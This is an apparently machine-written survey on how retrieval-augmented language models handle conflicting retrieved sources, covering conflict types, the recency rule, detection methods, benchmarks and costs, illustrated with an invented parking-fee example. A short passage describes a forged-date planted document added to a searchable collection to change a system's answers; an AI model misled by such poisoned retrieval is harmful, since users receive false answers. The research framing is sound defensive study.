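# Resolving conflicting retrieved sources in retrieval-augmented language models: when metadata is enough and when full verification is needed

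## How retrieved sources come to disagree, and what resolving them means

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how writing tends to continue, so its knowledge is limited to that text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets around this limit by first retrieving documents relevant to the question, which the model then uses to write its answer. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), and the method is now common. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the products whose search modes use it.

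Two retrieved documents conflict when they make statements that cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. The system can settle on an answer by comparing dates and publishers, or by reading both documents closely and perhaps searching for more. Close reading takes more time and money on every query that uses it, so it is useful to know when dates and publishers are enough.

### From the question to the answer

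In an invented example, a visitor asks a city's online assistant what an hour of street parking costs. One page the assistant can search, dated 2022, gives the fee as 2.00 euros an hour, and another, dated 2025, gives 2.50.

*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a fairly typical system for uploaded PDF files, which would handle the parking question as follows. Beforehand, the software cuts every document into chunks of at most 1,000 characters, and a small model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the question arrives, the software computes its embedding and fetches the 20 chunks with the closest embeddings. A reranker, a model that scores candidates for relevance, puts these in order. The top five and the question go into the prompt (the text that the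 language model receives), and the language model writes its answer.

This chain scores each chunk against the question but never compares the chunks with one another. Many systems add word matching to the embeddings, but *EvidentialRAG* (2026) points out that the usual retrieval methods do not represent whether the sources agree. Contradictory passages tend to be retrieved together because they are so alike. The two parking pages are about the same fee in nearly the same words, so both score high and end up in the prompt.

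In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often sources on the open web disagree. They took questions that earlier annotators had marked as unambiguous, fetched up to ten Google results for each, and paid people to look for differing answers. About 25% of the questions had differing answers, and 10% had at least three. They counted a conflict whenever two documents, read one at a time, led to different answers, so some of these conflicts are probably only apparent, with documents that look contradictory but describe different entities, periods, places, units or levels of detail. Cattan and colleagues give the example of a question about when Toyota "first came". Search snippets offer 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles show that the dates belong to different events, such as the founding of separate divisions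 and the release of the first cars.

### Three places where knowledge can conflict

Researchers use "knowledge conflict" for more than disagreement between documents. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi et al., 2024) sorts these conflicts by where the two clashing pieces of information are located.

- Inter-context conflict lies between the pieces of text in the prompt. The two parking pages are an instance, and this is what "source conflict" means here.
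- Context-memory conflict lies between a document and what the model learned in training. Suppose the training data put the fee at 1.80 euros: both retrieved pages then contradict the model.
- Intra-memory conflict lies inside the model. With no documents at all, it answers 1.80 to one wording of the question and 2.00 to another. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces this mainly to contradictions in the training data, and its authors knew of only two notable earlier studies of it.

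Asking the model the question once without any documents separates the first two. *ReCon* (2026) does this before building test cases of either kind. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same in a working system, comparing the answers with and without documents and following the documents when the answers differ. The comparison was right in 81 of 100 sampled cases.

A model's memory can also affect how it handles conflicts between retrieved documents, however. Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models readily accept a coherent document that contradicts their memory, but lean towards documents that match their memory when given a mix of both. A model that learned 2.00 euros in training would then favour the 2022 parking page for reasons unrelated to the merits of either page. So a system that gives the model both passages without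 resolving the conflict lets the training data influence which one the model favours.

### Detection, typing, resolution, answer

A system designed to handle conflicts first detects that sources disagree. It then identifies the type of conflict by working out why they disagree: the answer may have changed over time, the question may have several right answers, the matter may be contested, or a source may be wrong. Next it resolves the conflict by deciding what to answer. Finally, it writes an answer that makes that decision clear.

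When a system detects contradictions by checking every pair of documents, the number of checks grows quickly. Five documents make 10 pairs and twenty make 190, which Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, consider unworkable given the cost and time of each check. Pairwise checks also miss what Gokul and colleagues call conditional contradictions, which appear only when a third document is present. In the parking case, one page might give 2.00 euros for the northern district and another 2.50 for the southern one. These fees are consistent unless a third page states that the whole city has a single fee.

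Wang, Li and colleagues measured what each stage contributes by switching them off one at a time. On 500 questions, most with a conflict that a language model had written into the documents, their full system answered 71.4% correctly. Accuracy fell to 54.8% without detection, 58.2% without resolution, and 63.5% without typing, when the system treated every conflict as a factual clash. Because the conflicts were artificial and a language model did the grading, the sizes of these drops may not carry over to real collections. Still, the typing result suggests that a system can detect a conflict and then resolve it the wrong way.

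Resolution can end in four ways:

- choose one source and answer from it;
- combine the sources, because both are right about something;
- report the disagreement and leave the judgement to the reader;
- decline to answer.

Which of these is right depends on why the sources disagree. A person can also decide earlier. The system of Zahweh and colleagues holds a new chunk that contradicts an old one until the user keeps the old text, keeps the new text, writes a replacement, or keeps both with a tag that marks the disagreement as deliberate.

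Without such machinery, models do all four things, often badly. In *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025), an annotator reviewed 160 answers that four models gave to questions with conflicting passages and found half of them faulty. In 42% of the faulty cases, the model picked one answer without mentioning the others. In 17% it merged the answers, for instance by averaging numbers, which would give an incorrect fee of 2.25 euros for the parking question. In 13% it invented a detail to reconcile the sources, and in 5% it did not answer the question. Explicit instructions to look for conflicts raised the share of conflicting answer pairs that responses pointed out by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points across eight models, but slightly hurt the answers to questions where the sources agreed.

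When a model silently picks one side of a conflict, the choice is hard to catch from outside because the answer does have a source. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) asked the answer engine Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. It retrieved documents on both sides, including some on severe allergies, and replied with a plain yes. Common measures of faithfulness count a claim as supported if any one document supports it, so an answer like this can get a perfect score. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues instead check each claim against each document separately, which exposes claims that some sources support and others contradict.

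More recent models still have this problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the best score on conflicts that depend on time was 68.0%. They also found that the models tended to prefer whichever passage came first in the prompt. These models date from 2025 and current ones may do better, but a preference for the first passage is worrying in any system that orders passages by relevance score.

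Unresolved conflict can also make a model decline to answer rather than give a wrong answer. Zahweh and colleagues added altered revisions of documents to a collection and then asked 200 questions about the altered passages. With one of their rerankers, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 51.0%. The model repeated the false value in only 3% of answers, but it declined 42.5% of questions, up from 32.0%. The false values were often implausible, which presumably made them easy to reject. Implausibility would not help a model choose between 2.00 and 2.50 euros, since either figure could be right.

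### Two ways to resolve, and why the price matters

A system can read some features of a source without interpreting its full text, including metadata, such as the publication date and publisher, and surface features, such as numbers and names. The best-known rule based on these features is the recency rule, which favors the more recently dated source. Wang, Li and colleagues apply it to conflicts that their system classifies as temporal. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) rates sources by web address, and its instructions to the model rank government and university addresses highest. People use shortcuts too. When Liu, Ning and colleagues asked their annotators why they preferred one answer, the most common reason was that most of the results supported it. Few mentioned the date, but the questions were mostly trivia, where dates seldom matter.

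Full verification means that a model or a person reads the sources in full, and may fetch more evidence, before deciding between them. For example, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) give each document its own copy of the model. The copies debate over several rounds, and another copy summarises each round. With five documents and three rounds, a single question would take fifteen replies and three summaries.

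The price of checking for conflict matters because the check has to run before the system knows whether the sources disagree, so its cost and delay "add to every request" (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, measures both for identifying the type of conflict alone, with about nine search results per query. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a current general-purpose model, cost $3.65 per thousand queries and took a little over two seconds each time. Small classifiers that read the same results and return only probabilities cost at most $0.41 per thousand and took well under a second. Because these classifiers read the text, they fall between metadata checks, such as comparing two dates, which cost practically nothing, and full verification. Checking every pair of documents with a language model is much more expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues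 put it at $0.068 per query for five documents, or $68 per thousand. The two sets of prices come from different models and are only roughly comparable, but for a service with a million queries a day they come to $3,650 and $68,000 daily. If about a quarter of questions bring up a conflict, three quarters of that money is spent on questions where the sources agree.

### The parking fee, read four ways

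The simplest explanation for the two parking pages is that the city raised its fee. The recency rule compares 2022 with 2025 and correctly returns 2.50 euros, without anyone having to read the pages. Wang, Li and colleagues open with a similar example, in which guidelines from 2010 and 2020 recommend different amounts of vitamin D.

But the same two pages could have come about in other ways.

| Variant | What happened | Right answer |
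|---|---|---|
| Easy reading | The fee rose between 2022 and 2025 | 2.50 |
| Repost | A travel site republished an old text in 2025; the city had since cut the fee to 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Other zone | The 2022 page covers the outer districts and the 2025 page covers the centre | Both, each with its zone |
| Forged date | Someone put a 2025 date on a page with a false fee | 2.00 |

The zone variant is an apparent conflict, so choosing one source over the other would be a mistake. In the forged-date variant, the 2025 page is a planted document, which someone added to the searchable collection to change the system's answers.

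The dates and the amounts are identical in all four rows. If the publisher's name doesn't help either, a rule that uses only these signals must return the same answer for every row. The recency rule returns 2.50, which is right in the first row, wrong in the second and fourth, and half right in the third. The evidence that distinguishes the rows is an older copy of the reposted text, a line in the body of the page that names the streets it covers, and the city's own tariff notice. Full verification can find this evidence, but it takes more work. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how common each row is. In a collection where 95 of every 100 such pairs are genuine price rises, the recency rule is wrong on at most five, but in one full of reposts it could be wrong more than half the time.

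## Kinds of disagreement and the answer each one calls for

Before choosing between two sources, a system has to work out whether their statements conflict. In the zone variant of the parking example, the numbers differ but the statements are compatible, so different numbers alone don't show a conflict.

### When two statements conflict

A factual statement is about some entity (street parking in the city) and gives a value (2.50 euros) for one of its attributes (the hourly fee). It also holds for a certain period and within a certain scope, such as a district. Two statements conflict when all of the following are true:

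- they concern the same entity and the same attribute;
- their periods overlap;
- their scopes overlap;
- their values exclude each other.

If any of these fails, the conflict is only apparent. *Time and Space* (2026), which designs a memory for personal assistants, puts the core of this into a formula. Each statement $\rho$ has a validity interval $V(\rho)$, the stretch of time during which it holds, and a function $f$ that returns its value. Two statements conflict when

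$$V(\rho_1) \cap V(\rho_2) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad f(\rho_1) \perp f(\rho_2),$$

where $\perp$ means that the two values exclude each other. The designer has to supply that last relation. One of the paper's examples is that a person can be in only one place at a time, which is safe. Another is that a person has at most one active employer, which is less safe, since plenty of people hold two jobs. When the evidence gives only calendar dates, the system reports a potential conflict and leaves it to the user, because someone can accompany a relative in the morning and travel in the evening.

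Web pages seldom state their validity intervals. The date on the 2022 parking page records when it was written, and the fee may have applied for another week or another five years. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) gives the example of a 2020 statement that names Trump as president of the United States and a 2021 statement that names Biden. The two are consistent with the years attached, but they conflict if a system retrieves them without the years. A question about the current fee has much the same effect as dropping the years, because the system then treats both parking pages as answers for today. The outdated page therefore counts as a source conflict even though it was right when it was written.

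Researchers differ on whether a difference in granularity, or level of detail, counts as a conflict. One search result for "When did the Titanic set sail?" gives Wednesday 10 April 1912 and another gives April 1912. Cattan and colleagues count these as agreeing because the dates don't exclude each other. A third result mentions 11 April, when the ship anchored at Queenstown, but that is a different event and doesn't answer the question. Yang and colleagues list granularity as a type of conflict, with medical cases in which one diagnosis names a broad syndrome and the other a specific pathogen that falls under it. They accept that the two diagnoses are compatible, and they want the answer to give both levels and explain how they fit together.

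An underspecified question doesn't make clear which attribute is meant. For example, the world's biggest airport is King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia by land area, but Atlanta by passengers. Cattan and colleagues test for this by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once.

Contested opinions cause the opposite problem, because they meet the definition of a conflict but may have no right answer. For example, sources that address "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" give incompatible answers about the same entity and the same attribute, which meets every condition above. But no further document will show which side is right.

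### Five causes, five kinds of answer

Cattan and colleagues classify sets of search results by why the results differ, and define the expected behaviour for each type as the way a person would normally answer in that situation. The last column of the table gives the number of queries of each type in their benchmark, CONFLICTS.

| Type | Example question | Expected answer | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
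| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | A plain answer, with no added doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Who has the biggest airport? | The partial answers combined, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | A neutral summary of the sides | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | The most recent answer, perhaps with a note on older ones | 62 |
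| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | The reliable answer, ignoring the false source | 5 |

The benchmark contains 458 queries from existing datasets, chosen because they were likely to produce disagreement. Some ask about fast-changing facts, some depend on an unstated time or place, and some are yes/no questions with evidence on both sides. Each query comes with an average of 9.2 Google results. Because search snippets had proved misleading, as in the Toyota example, the researchers extracted the 512-token passage most relevant to the query from each full page. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled every query independently and then settled their differences, and a third expert reviewed the result.

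The annotators could also choose "Other", but none did. The researchers take this as evidence that the five types are comprehensive, though it is weaker than it seems because they picked the queries with these kinds of disagreement in mind. For the same reason, the counts don't show how common each type is in real search traffic. The researchers report 297 of the 458 queries as conflicting, but that includes the complementary ones, which are only apparent conflicts under the strict definition. Excluding those leaves 182, or about 40% of all queries.

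Only five of the benchmark's queries involve misinformation. Cattan and colleagues think this is because search engines rank unreliable pages below the top ten. A private document collection has no such filter, so the benchmark is a poor guide to false sources there.

### Cause and form

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on the limits of AI systems, divides conflicts differently, into temporal, numerical, entity and semantic ones. These labels describe the form of the discrepancy, which can be a difference in dates, figures, names or, more generally, meaning. According to the thesis, metadata alone can resolve temporal and numerical conflicts but not entity and semantic ones, and there are no intermediate cases. This division is attractive because a program can often identify the form of a conflict without understanding the text, whereas finding the cause usually takes some reading.

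But the form doesn't determine the right answer. The four variants of the parking example have the same form, but their causes differ. The fee rise involves outdated information, the zone variant involves complementary information, and the forged date involves misinformation. The repost also involves outdated information, but there the outdated text has the newer date.

The same thing happens with real queries. For the release date of season 5 of Prison Break, one source gives 4 April 2017 and another 30 May 2017. A program can easily compare the two dates, but the comparison doesn't show which is right, because the second source mistakenly gave the date the season ended. In the example of the two presidents, the sources differ in a name, which makes it an entity conflict, but a pair of dates settles it. The form of a conflict therefore suggests which easily checked signal to try, but it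 doesn't guarantee that the signal will work.

Other researchers mix the two principles or divide the causes differently. ConflictRAG, the system of Wang and colleagues, has three types of conflict. It settles temporal conflicts by the recency rule, and it treats subjective disagreements as opinion and presents all the views. It treats every other contradiction as factual and ranks the sources by scoring them on five criteria, including authority and specificity. This scheme has no type for complementary information. If the detection step flagged the two parking zones as a factual conflict, the system would look for the better source even though both are right.

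Yang and colleagues distinguish six types of conflict: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Ambiguity covers different entities that share a name, such as Peter Cusack the musician and Peter Cusack the rugby league player. Inferential conflicts appear only when a reader combines several pieces of evidence. A useful rule separates temporal conflicts from misinformation: in a temporal conflict, every source was true at some time. The 2.00 euro fee was once correct, but the forged fee never was. Applying the rule requires knowing the fee's history, which the two pages may not contain.

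### What knowing the type is worth

If the type of disagreement determines the right kind of answer, a model that knows the type should answer better. Cattan and colleagues tested this by having models answer the CONFLICTS queries from the search results under several conditions, including with no type given, with a type the model had predicted in an earlier step, and with the true type from the annotators. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the models that wrote answers, judged whether each answer showed the behaviour expected for the true type. It agreed with human judgements 89% of the time on 100 examples.

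Khatri and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2026 on 406 of the queries, after setting aside 52 to choose their settings. They wrote down the design before running it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the 2025 figures below, again wrote the answers. It wrote six for each query, one without a conflict type and one for each of the five types, for a total of 2,436. They scored each classifier on the answers for the types it predicted, so scores could differ between classifiers only because of their predictions. Two models judged the answers separately.

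| Type given to the answering model | Cattan and colleagues | Khatri and colleagues, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Khatri and colleagues, judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Predicted | 75.1% | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| True | 88.0% | 95.3% | 96.8% |

True types help in all three columns. Predicted types help in the first two, but with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the answers scored 1.4 points lower than with no type, a difference well within what chance could produce.

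It is unclear which judge to trust. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human annotators on 92% of a sample of 100 answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 87%, but about 90% of those answers were acceptable, so a judge that approved everything would have scored nearly as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also judging its own writing, which models tend to favour, and neither judge saw the search results. The safest conclusion is that supplying the correct type of disagreement raises scores by at least several points, but it is unproven that a type guessed by a model helps.

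The gain also varies by type of disagreement. Cattan and colleagues report results by type for a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before it answers. Its overall score rose by 21 points when it was given the true type of each disagreement. On contested questions its score rose from 36.2% to 87.9%, which accounts for about 13 of the 21 points when weighted by the number of queries. On outdated information and misinformation together, where the model has to choose the right source, its score rose only from 74.2% to 80.3%.

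Telling the model the type of disagreement barely changed the share of answers that contained the correct fact. On queries with a single correct answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share was 92.1% without the type and 91.7% with the true type. Khatri and colleagues likewise found that no condition lowered this share. Being told the type mostly stops a model from taking sides in a debate or presenting an old figure as a rival opinion. A model told that one of its sources is out of date still has to identify which one.

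### How well models name the type

Cattan and colleagues gave five models the query, the search results and definitions of the conflict types. The models named the right type for 53.1% to 65.3% of the queries. Always answering "no conflict" would be right for 35%.

Khatri and colleagues compared Gemini models with 11 decision models, small classifiers that return only probabilities over a fixed set of options. The decision models got between 50.0% and 67.0% right, with a median of 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 61.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash got 70.0%. Letting Gemini 3.8 Flash reason longer lowered its score to 66.7%. With 406 queries, differences of less than about five points are generally not significant, so most of the decision models are level with Gemini 2.5 Flash and behind Gemini 3.8 Flash.

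Answers based on the conflict types predicted by 10 of the 11 decision models showed the expected behaviour as often as answers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's predictions. This suggests that conflicts can be classified cheaply, but it is unclear whether predicted types improve answers.

Part of the difficulty comes from the types themselves. The researchers tried replacing the five-way question with five yes/no questions, including whether the results differ, whether all the answers could be correct at the same time, and whether the topic is contested. All 11 models became less accurate. The researchers traced Jev 1.13's failure to the question about all the answers being correct. On the development queries, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.81 for complementary information and 0.69 for conflicting opinions, too close to tell the two types apart. On the test queries, the combined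 yes/no answers classified 89 of the 102 contested questions as complementary information.

That question separates apparent conflicts from real ones, a distinction that Cattan and colleagues describe as subtle for people. For example, sources for and against online learning may each be right about the students they studied, so whether they are compatible depends on how charitably one reads them.

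No system handled misinformation well, but the test set has only four such cases. The decision models varied greatly on outdated information, though removing the publication dates made no measurable difference to any of them. Several were also unstable. Shuffling the search results changed the predicted type for 5.4% to 42.1% of queries, depending on the model, while rerunning the same input changed it for at most 9.4%.

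### Noticing the conflict in the first place

A system has to detect a disagreement before it can classify it. The older way to detect one is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. "Parking costs 2.50 euros an hour" contradicts "parking costs 2.00 euros an hour", entails "parking is not free", and is neutral towards "the meters take cards". Researchers train fairly small, fast classifiers on large sets of such pairs. The newer way is to use a general language model as a model judge, showing it both texts and asking whether they conflict.

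*LegalWiz* (2025) tested an NLI classifier and a model judge on contradictions within single legal documents. The classifier found 81.6% of them, but only 37.3% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. The model judge found 76.3%, and 74.4% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. An NLI classifier used alone would therefore send many harmless pairs to whatever resource-intensive step comes next.

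One remedy is to narrow down the candidates first. In *HVM-GraphRAG*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) extract facts from documents and group those that share an entity, or an entity and a relation. They then ask a language model which groups contain a real contradiction, since facts can overlap without contradicting each other.

Spelling out the definition of a conflict for the judge worked badly for Zahweh and colleagues. One of their two judges had to confirm the same entity, the same period, the same attribute and mutually exclusive values before it reported a conflict. They expected it to be stricter than their other judge, but it wasn't, and on one test set it flagged 49% of the neutral pairs. It found 86.3% of the contradictions when a passage contained one claim but only 52.0% when a passage contained six, because the four-part format made it settle on a single pair of claims and ignore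 the rest. The other judge, which had a looser prompt, stayed at about 85% but raised more false alarms.

A judge can miss even a plain contradiction. When Zahweh and colleagues examined what their looser judge had missed in PDF files, they typically found passages that were identical except for one name or number. The judge had detected the difference but classified it as immaterial. The old and revised versions of a parking tariff would differ in the same way.

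### Explicit and implicit conflicts

Yang and colleagues call a conflict explicit if a reader needs at most one inferential step to see it, and implicit if it takes two or more. The two parking fees are an explicit conflict. An implicit conflict would arise if one page said that residents of the northern district park free and another said that every driver on Mill Street pays 2.50 euros. To see it, the reader has to work out that Mill Street is in the northern district and that some of the district's residents park there.

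Detectors of both kinds do worse on implicit conflicts. *eTracer* (2026) reports F1 scores for two off-the-shelf NLI classifiers, two large models used as judges, and the detector it proposes. F1 combines the share of conflicts found with the share of flagged conflicts that are real.

| Detector | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large (NLI) | 57.4 | 45.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (NLI) | 67.3 | 53.3 |
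| GPT-4o (judge) | 89.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (judge) | 91.3 | 81.5 |
| *eTracer* | 95.2 | 85.4 |

Zahweh and colleagues found a similar gap with real contradictions from Wikipedia. Their judge caught 75.2% of the explicit ones and 53.6% of those that required reasoning. Their full system would catch fewer, because it compares only passages with similar embeddings, and about one in six contradictory pairs was worded too differently to qualify. GPT-4o and the model behind their judge are both from 2024, and current models may have narrowed the gap.

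The likely reason is that detectors rely on surface cues such as negations, antonyms and mismatched figures, and an implicit conflict has few of these. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, built a detector that describes each passage by a set of learned slots and looks for slots that the two passages fill with different values. They found that these values encoded the numbers in the sentence. Such a detector would do well on parking fees and badly on Mill Street. They also found that a system could largely solve the standard benchmarks by looking at only one of the two passages, so high scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence that a system can detect contradictions.

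The benchmarks also contain few hard cases. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that earlier benchmarks mostly test conflicts over a single fact, while real discrepancies often involve several connected facts. Language models often fail to write harder test cases unless they are shown real examples. Gokul and colleagues showed annotators 40 artificial conditional contradictions, in which a third document makes the first two incompatible, and the annotators saw a conflict in only 17. Either the conflicts were hard to see or the model that wrote them had often failed to create one.

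Yang and colleagues also tested whether conflicts can be detected from a language model's internal activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, matched inputs with and without a conflict, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations from every layer to tell the two apart. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random conflicting input above a random consistent one, where 0.5 is guessing. For most types of conflict, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle and later layers. A larger open model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed the same trends.

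The probe stayed near chance on implicit conflicts of perspective. These came from news articles in which left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets report the same event with different facts and emphasis, but no sentence in one article contradicts a sentence in another. The probe's score was high throughout when the sources openly affirmed or denied the same claim.

There are two reasons for caution about these results. The explicit and implicit cases came from different datasets, so the number of inferential steps wasn't the only thing that varied. Many of the consistent versions were also made by removing the conflicting documents, so the probe may partly have been responding to the amount of text.

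The number of steps can't be the whole explanation. The researchers classify 93.5% of their temporal conflicts as implicit, yet temporal conflicts were among the first that the probe could detect, probably because the texts contain explicit dates. Although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations contained the information that the sources disagreed, it answered only 19.5% of the temporal questions correctly.

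## What dates, numbers and names can settle

Signals that are easy to check can help a system detect or resolve a disagreement between sources, but few are good at both. The different amounts on the two parking pages suggest a conflict but don't show which amount is right. Pages from 2022 and 2025 usually agree, so different dates don't suggest a conflict, but they can settle one that the system has already found.

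### Dates and the recency rule

A program can find a document's date in the web page's code, the file's properties, the web address, or a phrase such as "updated on 3 March 2025". To apply its recency rule, ConflictRAG, a system by Wang and colleagues, takes dates from metadata or uses a language model to extract them from the text. It then ranks the documents from newest to oldest, gives the latest value, and mentions how that value has changed.

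The rule is more reliable for facts that change often. Suppose a city changes its parking fee once every four years on average, at random moments. The chance that a statement made $t$ years ago still holds is $e^{-t/4}$. If the visitor asks in 2026, that chance is 78% for the 2025 page and 37% for the 2022 page, so the later date is a good reason to prefer 2.50 euros. If the fee changed only once every forty years on average, the chances would be 98% and 90%. The dates would give little reason to prefer either page, and a mistake in one page would be a more likely explanation for the disagreement.

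The rule needs five premises, and each can fail in the parking example.

| Premise | A case where it fails | Recency rule | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact changes over time | The question is when the city installed its first meter; the 2022 page gives 1989 and the 2025 page swaps two digits | 1998 | 1989 |
| Both sources are about the same thing | The 2022 page covers the outer districts and the 2025 page the centre | 2.50 | Both, each with its zone |
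| The date marks when the statement was true | A travel site reposted an old text in 2025 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| The newer source is not simply wrong | A blogger misremembered the fee in 2025 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| The newer statement still holds | The fee rose to 3.00 in January 2026 | 2.50 | 3.00 |

A forged date deliberately breaks the same premise as the repost. The last row is easy to overlook because the rule only ranks the retrieved sources, and the newest of them may still be out of date. The first row also has an exception. When historians correct a date, the newer source is better even though the fact never changed.

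The hardest premise to check is that a date marks the time when a statement was true, because one document can have separate dates for when it was written, edited and collected by a search tool. If a clerk corrects a spelling mistake on the 2022 page in 2026, its edit date becomes later than that of the 2025 page. A document can also take effect long after its publication. A 2024 council decision that sets a new fee from January 2026 is older than a 2025 leaflet with the old fee, but the decision is the one to believe in 2026.

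Some language models confuse the time a page was edited with the date a copy of it was collected. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with two revisions of the same Wikipedia page, each labeled with its edit time and collection date. In one pair, the older revision places the hockey player Jordan Harris at the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one places him at the Boston Bruins. The models had to answer for a stated day in July 2025, when the newer revision was already available.

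The researchers then swapped the two collection dates, so that the older copy appeared to have been fetched on the day in question. The texts and edit times stayed the same, so the right answer did too. Across 595 pages, the share of answers that matched the newer revision fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling the models to ignore collection dates recovered almost none of the loss. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were exceptions, with drops of 0.4 to 2.3 points that could be chance. Swapping dates that were months away from the one in question also had little effect on the open models, so the problem arises mainly when a document's collection date falls on or near the date the user asks about.

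### What the evidence says about trusting the newer source

The recency rule works well when its premises hold. Oh and colleagues also had a program select the latest revision available on the date in question and show the model only that one. On questions about the earlier of two dates, this raised the share of matching answers by 15.0 to 30.9 percentage points compared with showing the model both revisions. The conditions were ideal, since both texts came from the same page and the edit times were known. Even here, the researchers warn, the rule can discard a later correction of the statement it keeps.

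In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested ranking documents by both relevance and date. They used 317 cases in which official guidance or law had reversed, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the Chevron doctrine, which had required judges to defer to federal agencies. After reading one outdated document, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without documents. When the search step returned one current and two outdated documents, ranking by relevance and date reduced such errors by 4.6 to 10.0 points. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents up the ranking.

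In the same study, telling models when guidance expired helped far more than giving them only dates. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old guidance twice, once with a question date before it expired and once with a date after. Given only the dates, the models barely changed their answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the information was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less. A field such as "valid until 31 December 2025" is therefore worth adding to any collection whose owner can supply it.

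The DRQA benchmark shows how badly models can do without dates. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built it from 568 invented facts about companies, so that no model could know the answers from training. Each question comes with one correct document, along with stale, false and irrelevant ones. The stale documents are written as if current, and the model receives no dates except any mentioned in the texts. Three models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered 11.4% to 17.8% of the questions correctly with five documents per question, and 7.4% to 10.9% with ten.

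The correct documents in DRQA are dated at most three months before the benchmark was created and the stale ones at least six months before, so a program with access to the dates could remove every stale document. Li and colleagues note that their results don't show what such a rule could do. The rule might not remove all the false documents, which were wrong from the start. The scores may also be low because the models were small and because a language model graded the answers without a check against human graders.

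### The October 2026 date test

A recent result suggests that dates may hardly matter. Khatri and colleagues, whose comparison of conflict-type classifiers appeared in the previous section, expected dates to cause trouble because one provider lists ordering dates as a known weakness of its model. They ran each of their 11 decision models twice more on the same 406 queries, once without publication dates and once with each search result's recency rank added. None of the 22 comparisons showed a significant change in accuracy, and the largest shift was 2.5 points.

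The researchers think the models recognise outdated sources by their content, such as clashing values and phrases like "former" or "as of". Their results for the 55 queries with outdated information fit this. For most models, removing the dates changed the number of these queries they recognised by only one or two, and the largest change was an improvement, from 31 to 36.

This shows that the classifiers don't need publication dates to identify the type of a conflict. It doesn't show that dates are useless for resolving one, because none of the 22 comparisons tested whether a model could tell which source was right. The recency rule is a few lines of code, so it works the same way whether or not a classifier uses dates. Resolution could be tested by picking the newest result for each query labelled as outdated and counting how often it contained the right answer. Even for identifying conflict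 types, 406 queries are too few to rule out an effect of a few points.

Some models give dates too much weight. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) put invented publication dates in front of passages and had seven models from 2024 or earlier rank them by relevance. The models moved passages with newer dates up, in one case by 95 places, and the average year among the top ten moved later by as much as 4.78 years. The larger models did this less, but none avoided it. A model that ranks this way favors newer sources without checking any of the conditions that would justify doing so, including whether the fact changes at all.

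A recent document may also fail to answer the question. The benchmark *FRESCO* (2026) deliberately includes current passages that lack the evidence, along with passages whose full answer is out of date. A system that sorts by date alone would rank the current passages first. It is safer to find the passages that state a value, then compare dates only among those.

### Numbers

Numbers are mainly useful for detecting conflicts. A program can extract every amount in two passages with simple text patterns and compare them in microseconds. This helps because language models miss many conflicts. In *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the best of 13 models recognised only 44.3% of the factual conflicts in the retrieved documents, and GPT-4.1 recognised 18.5%. But comparing raw numbers raises many false alarms, so the program has to put both numbers into the same form first.

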